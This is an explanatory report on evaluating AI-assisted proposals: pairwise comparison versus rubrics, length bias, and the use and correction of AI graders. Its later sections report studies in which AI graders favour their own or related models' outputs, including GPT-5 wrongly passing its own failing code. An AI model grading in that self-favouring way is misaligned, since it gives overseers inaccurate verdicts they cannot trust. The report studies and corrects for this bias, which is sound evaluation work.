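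According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and led No More Marking to stop exploring an adaptive system. Bramley told Kimbell that a milder form of adaptive pairing would remove the inflation after 15 rounds. For the firm's 60 proposals, 15 rounds would take 450 comparisons. The firm has time for only about 100, so it should choose its pairs at random or by a fixed plan.

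### Fifty-one lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared paired judgements with rubrics on legal work that AI produced alone. The 30 tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief or a checklist for closing a share purchase, came from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 13 criteria on average.

To test both methods fairly, the researchers needed outputs whose order of quality did not depend on either one. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, they generated 50 versions at each level.

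The researchers deliberately made the quality levels hard to tell apart. When GPT-5.4 compared excellent outputs with good ones, it chose the excellent one 69 times out of 100. Other ways of varying quality had produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers worried that these would make comparison too easy.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. Altogether they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

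| Measure | Comparing in pairs | Scoring with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate: how often the output from the higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparison was better on every measure, but whether it saves time depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs need three scores or three comparisons. Sixty outputs need 60 scores, or 300 comparisons if each output appears in ten. At the lawyers' pace, those comparisons would take 9.6 minutes per output, about twice as long as scoring each one once.

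### Why 67% and 0.908 describe the same judgements

The two measures of accuracy differ so much because the win rate is based on single judgements and the rank correlation on pooled ones. For each task, Yang and colleagues combined about 17 lawyers' comparisons into one ranking of the three levels, then checked it against the intended ranking.

Pooling judgments turns a modest advantage in accuracy into a large one. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64%. Win rates and rank correlations also use different scales, since random guessing gives a win rate of 50% but an average rank correlation of 0.

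Adding more graders also can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Averaging their scores removes the lawyers' random errors, but the resulting order will still be wrong. The pooled rubric scores put neighbouring quality levels in the right order only 57% of the time, compared with 88% for pooled comparisons. A firm that can make only one comparison per pair should expect accuracy closer to the 67%.

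### What the rubrics missed

When Yang and colleagues compared outputs on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent output scored higher than the intermediate one only slightly more often than it scored lower (14.1% versus 10.5% of all comparisons).

The rubrics overlapped with the six qualities. In five of the rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched at least one quality, mostly completeness. An intermediate output could therefore earn many of the same points as an excellent one by covering the same topics, even if it argued less well. Rubrics that the researchers had tested on pilot outputs and revised might have done better.

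The intended order may not be the true order of quality either. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed least with the intended order under both methods. They preferred the higher-level output in 55.7% of their comparisons, while lawyers with four to seven years' experience did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been less careful or less impressed by what the prompt produced.

The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real brief may be thorough but unclear, which makes it harder to compare with one that is clear but thin. Yang and colleagues tested such mixed outputs only with GPT-5.4, which still did better with comparisons than with rubrics (58% against 45%).

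### A preference for longer answers

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the output from the higher level was also the longer one, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have seemed an almost perfect judge. The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker output in 300 of the pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge their pairs again. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

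To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. In percentage points, this gives two equations:

- 50 + quality + length = 70.3
- 50 + quality − length = 43.7

The effect of length is then 13.3 points (half the difference between the two win rates), or about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The remaining 7.0 points reflect quality. With only 12 lawyers, the 66% estimate is imprecise (95% interval: about 44% to 94%).

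As in the clinical study, part of the preference for length may be sound judgement, because the longer new versions may also have gained useful content. But the lawyers were no more likely to choose the higher-level output when the difference in length was large than when it was small. They may have noticed which document was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was.

With length balanced, the excellent outputs win 57% of the time under the same assumption, not much above the 54.2% for rubrics across all pairs. However, the lawyers did not score the new versions with rubrics, and rubrics that emphasise completeness may also favour length. Comparison may still be the better method for this kind of work, but probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

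Length could easily distort the firm's study, because AI systems often write at length. A page limit is the simplest precaution. The firm can also report results separately for pairs in which the AI-assisted proposal was longer and pairs in which it was shorter. If AI-assisted proposals win 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, the average of 60% is a rough estimate of their win rate with length balanced.

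### Two minutes or an hour

The lawyers' comparisons took about two minutes, while those in *GDPval* took over an hour. Most of this difference probably comes from the work being compared. *GDPval* used tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, and the outputs could be slide decks, spreadsheets, design files or videos. Graders also had up to 17 reference files to consult per task.

Graders in *GDPval* also wrote detailed reasons for their choices and sometimes ranked more than two outputs at once. In *JudgmentBench*, each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so after the first pair, they had always seen at least one of the two before. Its instructions also encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on a judgement. *GDPval* reports an average time, which a few very long comparisons can raise, while *JudgmentBench* reports a median.

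Some of the lawyers may also have skimmed. The lawyers chose the higher-level output in 70.8% of comparisons that took longer than the median time, and in 64.9% of faster ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

Comparing two outputs can make the decision easier, but it does not reduce the reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about ten seconds to rate a caption, much of it spent reading, and were not significantly faster when comparing captions. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were substantially faster for artworks, which need no reading, but only five people took part. The firm's graders will spend most of their time reading proposals, so their times will probably be closer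 to those in *GDPval*.

Even with an hour for each comparison, the *GDPval* experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each choice as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so they half agree if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Graders who tossed a coin to pick the winner would agree 50% of the time, or about 56% if they chose at random among all three options.

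The hour did produce useful explanations. By sorting the graders' written reasons, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. (Expert comparisons were so expensive that OpenAI also built an automated grader.)

### Coherence and repetition

Ranking can work well for one quality and poorly for another. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had people judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by AI systems and one reference summary. For each quality, 60 people rated the summaries from 1 to 7 and another 60 ranked each article's summaries without ties.

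The table shows agreement on individual summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It also shows how closely the five systems' average scores matched between two halves of the data.

| Quality and method | Agreement on summaries | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
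| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence and needed less working time to reach the same accuracy, but rating was more reliable for repetition. Most repetition ratings were 7, meaning the summary didn't repeat itself at all. People who had to rank five such summaries may have ordered them almost at random, and some complained that ranking them was difficult.

If nearly all the firm's proposals named their sources, ranking them on that would cause the same problem, so the firm should keep source-naming as a yes-or-no check. Ranking is better for qualities that vary widely, such as how convincing the argument is. The firm can also let graders say that two proposals are about equal, as the physicians could when they compared clinical answers.

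### What a ranking leaves out

A place in a ranking, like a single overall mark, gives the consultant no detailed feedback and leaves a colleague no separate scores to check. Graders could justify each choice in writing, but Holmes and colleagues point out that someone would then have to collate a very large number of statements.

Rankings also have no fixed standard. If every proposal improved by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. The strengths in the Bradley-Terry model show how far apart the proposals are, but not whether any of them is good. For the same reason, the firm can't compare this year's strengths with next year's unless some proposals appear in both studies.

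The information lost by ranking matters most when every output fails, because one of them still comes first. *GDPval* partly avoids this problem by comparing each model's work with a professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 study, and graders judged 47.6% of its outputs to be at least as good as the professional's. But a model can win such a comparison because the professional did poor work.

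The firm can add a standard to the ranking by including proposals of known quality, called anchors. Holmes and colleagues gave their examiners six or seven anchor answers for each question, which the principal examiner chose to represent different levels. The firm could use a proposal from its pilot as an anchor, choosing one that its partners consider just good enough to send. If every other proposal ranked below it, the firm would know that none of them was ready. Graders can also take a few seconds after reading each proposal to answer yes or no to "could this go to the client?"

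### A one-page guide for comparing proposals

Graders can be given guidance for comparing proposals. Before Ofqual's examiners began, the principal examiners drew a one-page map of what makes a good answer to each question. It showed how the parts of a good answer relate to one another, with larger bubbles for the more important parts. In a day of training, the examiners practised applying the map to the anchor answers. They also received sticky labels printed with the map, so they could note an answer's strengths and weaknesses as they ranked it.

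The examiners' rankings with the map were no less consistent than marking. The study had no group that worked without the map, so it could not show whether the map improved their judgements. Yang and colleagues also suggest using a rubric to inform comparisons rather than to produce scores, but they leave this for future research.

The firm's guide could list the top four criteria from its experts' ranking, with the soundness of the recommendation most prominent, and remind graders not to reward length for its own sake. Graders would consider the four criteria together, without scoring them, then write one sentence about what decided each proposal's place in the ranking. Like a short rubric, a short guide may draw graders' attention away from a serious fault it doesn't mention, so the separate checks for invented sources and other basic requirements should stay.

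Each grader could save reading time by ranking a stack of proposals instead of judging separate pairs. If reading a proposal takes 15 minutes and placing it takes five, a grader can rank 36 proposals in 12 hours. Five graders could then rank all 60 proposals three times within the same 3,600 minutes, which would otherwise be enough for three graders to score each proposal on only two criteria. Placing a proposal may take longer than five minutes, since Ofqual's examiners needed about 15 minutes to read and place much shorter answers. Anchors should help, because a grader can first decide which two anchors a proposal falls between and then compare it only with its neighbours.

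A ranking of 36 proposals implies a winner for 630 pairs, but the firm should not treat these as 630 separate judgements, because a grader who misreads one proposal and places it too low affects many pairs at once. The firm can measure reliability more accurately by checking how closely different graders' rankings match on the proposals they share.

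## Can AI graders take over the criteria people have no time for?

The consulting firm's experts had time to judge 12 extra criteria on only 20 of its 60 proposals. An AI grader can mark those criteria on all 60, and comparing its marks with the experts' on the 20 shows how far to trust it. AI graders agree with people fairly well on many yes-or-no checks. But they tend to give higher marks to text that they or related models wrote, which could make AI assistance look more helpful than it is.

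### Testing the AI grader on a sample

The firm gives the AI grader each proposal, the criteria and instructions for applying them, and gets back a verdict on each criterion. With 12 criteria and 60 proposals, there are 720 verdicts. The experts grade their random sample of 20 without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. The firm then compares the two sets of verdicts one criterion at a time, because an AI grader may be good at finding sources but bad at judging whether a market estimate is realistic.

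A sensible standard is for the AI grader to agree with experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, which the firm can measure in its pilot. Suppose two experts agree 88% of the time on whether a proposal names its sources and 72% on whether its estimates are realistic. If the AI grader agrees with them 87% of the time on sources and 58% on estimates, it could take over the first criterion but not the second. If two experts agree hardly more often than chance would predict, their grades aren't reliable enough to test the AI grader against.

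Testing the AI grader on twenty proposals gives only a rough estimate of how often it agrees with the experts. If it matches them on 18, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. The firm can narrow this range by adding its pilot proposals to the test.

Some evaluators also show the AI grader a few outputs that people have already marked. These examples should include about as many noes as yeses. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested an AI grader on answers to questions about videos. When most of its examples were yeses, it accepted far too many answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one test by 26.8 percentage points. An equally strong skew towards no did not make it too strict. The examples should not come from the 20 proposals in the sample, or the test will make the AI grader look better than it is.

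### One score or many verdicts

*GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random choices would produce 50% to 56% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the experts' margin.

How an evaluator instructs an AI grader also matters. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on four sets of work that experts had already scored. They tested five models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

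In the simplest method, the model received the whole rubric and gave one score. In criteria decomposition, another model first split the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria. In the list-of-items method, the AI grader answered yes or no to each item on an existing list, and the researchers added up the answers. The last two methods used software to rewrite or tune the instructions. They rarely helped and sometimes did much worse.

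The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale, for three of the models.

| Work and method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, whole rubric | 13.4% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| School essays, decomposition | 13.6% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Replies to harmful requests, whole rubric | 9.8% | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| Replies to harmful requests, decomposition | 23.5% | 25.1% | 38.7% |
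| Biology answers, whole rubric | 12.0% | 17.5% | 26.3% |
| Biology answers, list of items | 14.4% | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| AI agents ordering DNA, whole rubric | 3.8% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| AI agents ordering DNA, list of items | 8.6% | 13.1% | 8.1% |

Dev and colleagues recommend grading with the whole rubric by default. However, an AI model made the trees that did badly, by splitting up rubrics that people had written for a single overall score. For the biology answers, where each question had its own list of up to 22 items, marking the items separately helped the weaker models. Huynh and colleagues also found that separate questions helped on yes-or-no checks. The RAND results are therefore a good reason not to let a model split up the firm's rubric, but a weaker reason not to give it a list that experts wrote. A single overall score would also be of little use to a firm that wants to hand over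 only some of its criteria.

GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' essay scores than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. On the biology answers, it did about as well as three research assistants with little training in biology. These results support replacing non-expert graders with GPT-4.1, but the consulting firm's graders are experts.

### Partial credit and reworded criteria

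*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI graders on long research reports written by AI agents. People wrote all 2,593 grading criteria, which covered 101 tasks. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and nine human experts did the same for 303 reports.

The researchers measured agreement with the macro F1 score. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the experts agreed when the AI grader gave that verdict with how often the AI grader gave it when the experts did. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the verdicts, so an AI grader cannot score well by always choosing the most common verdict. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts, and 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

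Part of that gain comes from having fewer verdicts to guess from. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. The AI graders still did better with two verdicts after accounting for chance, covering about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement, compared with only a third with three verdicts. The firm should therefore prefer yes-or-no criteria for the AI grader, unless partial credit matters enough to justify an expert's time.

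Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study, raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three points out of 100. Having an AI model expand and reword the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed what the criteria meant or emphasised.

More careful rewriting did less damage but brought no clear benefit. In October 2026, *Agreement Without Alignment* used a panel of five AI graders: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 then clarified only the parts of each rubric on which the panel disagreed most.

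With clearer wording, agreement within the panel of models on news summaries rose by 0.07 from 0.58, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but the panel's rank correlation with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Clearer wording can evidently lead several models to interpret a criterion the same way without leading them to interpret it as experts do. A panel is cheap, at about $237 for almost 130,000 grading requests, but agreement among its models cannot replace a sample graded by experts.

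### Models that prefer their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the 620 questions from Feng and colleagues' clinical study. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight anonymized answers to each question.

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. The researchers therefore compared the rank each of the eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

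Hiding the names did not prevent this, and revealing them reduced the gap only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions tested both ways. The models probably respond to something in the text, such as its style or format. Removing the rubric made almost no difference either. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong.

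A strict AI grader can still favour its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have concluded it was biased against its own work.

Yes-or-no criteria reduce this bias but do not remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether computer code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests to check the verdicts. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It was right on 97% of all verdicts, so this ratio compares two low error rates. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several models.

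On HealthBench's medical criteria, GPT-5 scored its own output about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after allowing for its general strictness. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when models compared two outputs directly, though they left GPT-5 and Claude out of that test. So the firm should be wary of using comparisons with an AI grader, even though human lawyers did better with them than with rubrics. Combining the verdicts of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

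### Grading people who used AI

These experiments compared one model's work with another's, but half of the consulting firm's proposals may contain AI-written text and the other half should not. An AI grader that preferred AI writing in general would favour the first half, even if it came from a different company than the consultants' AI system.

Ansari and colleagues cite research by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues suggesting that AI graders may prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, mostly because of the AI answers' length and wording. In one experiment, long answers kept high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. In their own data, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking.

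A randomised trial shows how researchers have dealt with this risk. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, some with the help of an assistant based on GPT-4.1. People with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less when working without the assistant, but only 0.139 higher when working with it.

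GPT-5-mini graded every answer ten times against a detailed rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores. For 83% of the answers, the highest and lowest scores were less than 1.5 points apart on a scale from 0 to 10. But GPT-5-mini was often grading the writing of a related model, because the assistant also came from OpenAI and 64% of the participants who used it pasted its text into their answers in full.

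The researchers had two economics students grade 117 of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI. They told the students not to mark an answer down because it seemed too good to have been written without AI. The students' average marks correlated at 0.95 with the AI grader's.

That is strong evidence that the AI grader could tell good answers from bad ones, but weak evidence that it treated both groups equally. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, half of the participants have AI, and their answers are 2.5 points better on average. If a grader was perfect except for adding an undeserved point to every AI-assisted answer, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores. A more direct test would check whether the AI grader's scores exceeded the students' marks by more on AI-assisted answers than on the others.

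Cruces and colleagues also regraded every answer with models from two other companies. The benefit of AI looked somewhat larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 and somewhat smaller with Gemini Flash 3.0, so a bias toward OpenAI's writing is unlikely to explain the benefit. All three models could still be biased toward AI prose in general.

Their main finding, that the gap between more and less educated participants narrowed, is less vulnerable to grader bias toward AI text than the overall benefit is, because it compares the gains of two groups that both had AI. If graders favored AI text equally in both groups, the effect would cancel out. It might not cancel entirely, since less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the assistant's text unchanged, but the gap narrowed by nearly the same amount with all three graders.

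### Correcting the AI grader's scores

If experts mark a random sample, the firm can estimate the AI grader's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For a yes-or-no criterion,

corrected share = AI grader's share of yeses − (AI grader's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample).

Suppose the firm later collects 600 proposals, half of them written with AI. The AI grader marks all 600 on whether they compare two countries, and experts mark 50 from each group.

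| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader's yeses among the 250 proposals outside the sample | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| In the sample: AI grader yes, experts no | 8 of 50 | 4 of 50 | |
| In the sample: AI grader no, experts yes | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | |
| Estimated bias | 14 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| Corrected share | 66% | 56% | 10 points |

The correction halves the apparent effect of AI. The firm has to calculate the correction separately for each group, because subtracting the average bias of nine points from both would leave the difference at 20. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, similarly advise splitting the human-graded sample according to whether the work came from the AI grader's own model family.

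The correction also adds uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of a corrected share, which amounts to

p × (1 − p) / n + (e − b²) / m.

Here p is the AI grader's share of yeses, n is the number of outputs that only the AI grader marked, and m is the number in the experts' sample. The AI grader and the experts differ on a share e of that sample, and b is the bias.

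The correction reduces the difference from 20 points to 10 and raises the margin of error from about 8 points to 17. The smaller margin is misleading because it ignores the bias. Using only the experts' 100 marks would give a margin of 19, so the AI grader's 500 extra verdicts have added very little. If the AI grader had made 5 mistakes in the sample instead of 15, the margin would have been about 12.

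In the firm's present study, experts check only ten proposals from each group. With the same error rates, the corrected margin would be about 43 points, no better than with the experts' marks alone. In a small study, an AI grader can therefore help most on criteria where it hardly ever makes mistakes.

The usual correction requires a random sample. If the firm had experts check only the proposals that looked doubtful, it would probably overestimate how often the AI grader is wrong. *Metric Match* (2026) describes ways to choose more informative samples, but its own method is designed to measure how well AI and human scores agree, not to correct an average.

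### Other tests for favouritism

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a regression to estimate self-preference in AI graders. It predicts a grader's score from the human score for the same output, and measures how much higher the grader's score is when the grader itself or a related model wrote the output. Among older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own outputs and those of related models.

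The firm could use the same method with an indicator for AI assistance. A weakness, as the researchers acknowledge, is that human scores are imprecise. If AI-assisted proposals are better but the experts' scores capture this only roughly, some of the real improvement will appear as bias in the regression. Averaging two experts' scores reduces the problem.

The firm can also test the AI grader before the study begins. It could take ten pilot proposals written without AI and have the consultants' AI system reword them without changing the facts, the argument or the length. After an expert confirms that the content is unchanged, the AI grader marks both versions in separate sessions. If the reworded versions score higher on "compares two countries", the AI grader is responding to style on a criterion that should not depend on it.

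Using an AI grader from a different company removes one source of bias, and regrading with a second model shows whether the result depends on the choice of grader. Neither step can detect a preference that all the models share, so the firm still needs experts to mark proposals from both groups.

### Which criteria to hand over

The safest criteria to hand over to an AI grader are those about whether the proposal contains something specific, such as the source of each market estimate, the import duty or a comparison of two countries. If a short program can do the check, as it can for page length, the firm should use that instead, because its result won't be biased by the writing style.

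Experts should keep grading the soundness of the recommendation, the realism of the estimates and whether the work is ready for the client, because these criteria matter most to the firm's conclusion and depend on knowledge of the industry. Tone should also be graded by experts or dropped, because on HealthBench, AI graders' self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. It was relatively weak for criteria about following instructions, and stronger for criteria that subtract points for a fault.

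Disagreement between AI graders is a useful warning that a criterion may not suit them. When Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which models disagreed most, self-preference fell. The firm could run two or three models in its pilot and leave any criterion on which they disagree to the experts. Criteria on which the models agree must still pass the comparison with the experts' marks.

Rare but serious faults, such as invented sources, need different treatment because the sample will contain too few of them to test the AI grader. The AI grader can still search all 60 proposals and flag every source it cannot match to a real publication, and a clerk can look those up. Someone should also check the sources in a few unflagged proposals to see whether the AI grader missed any invented ones.
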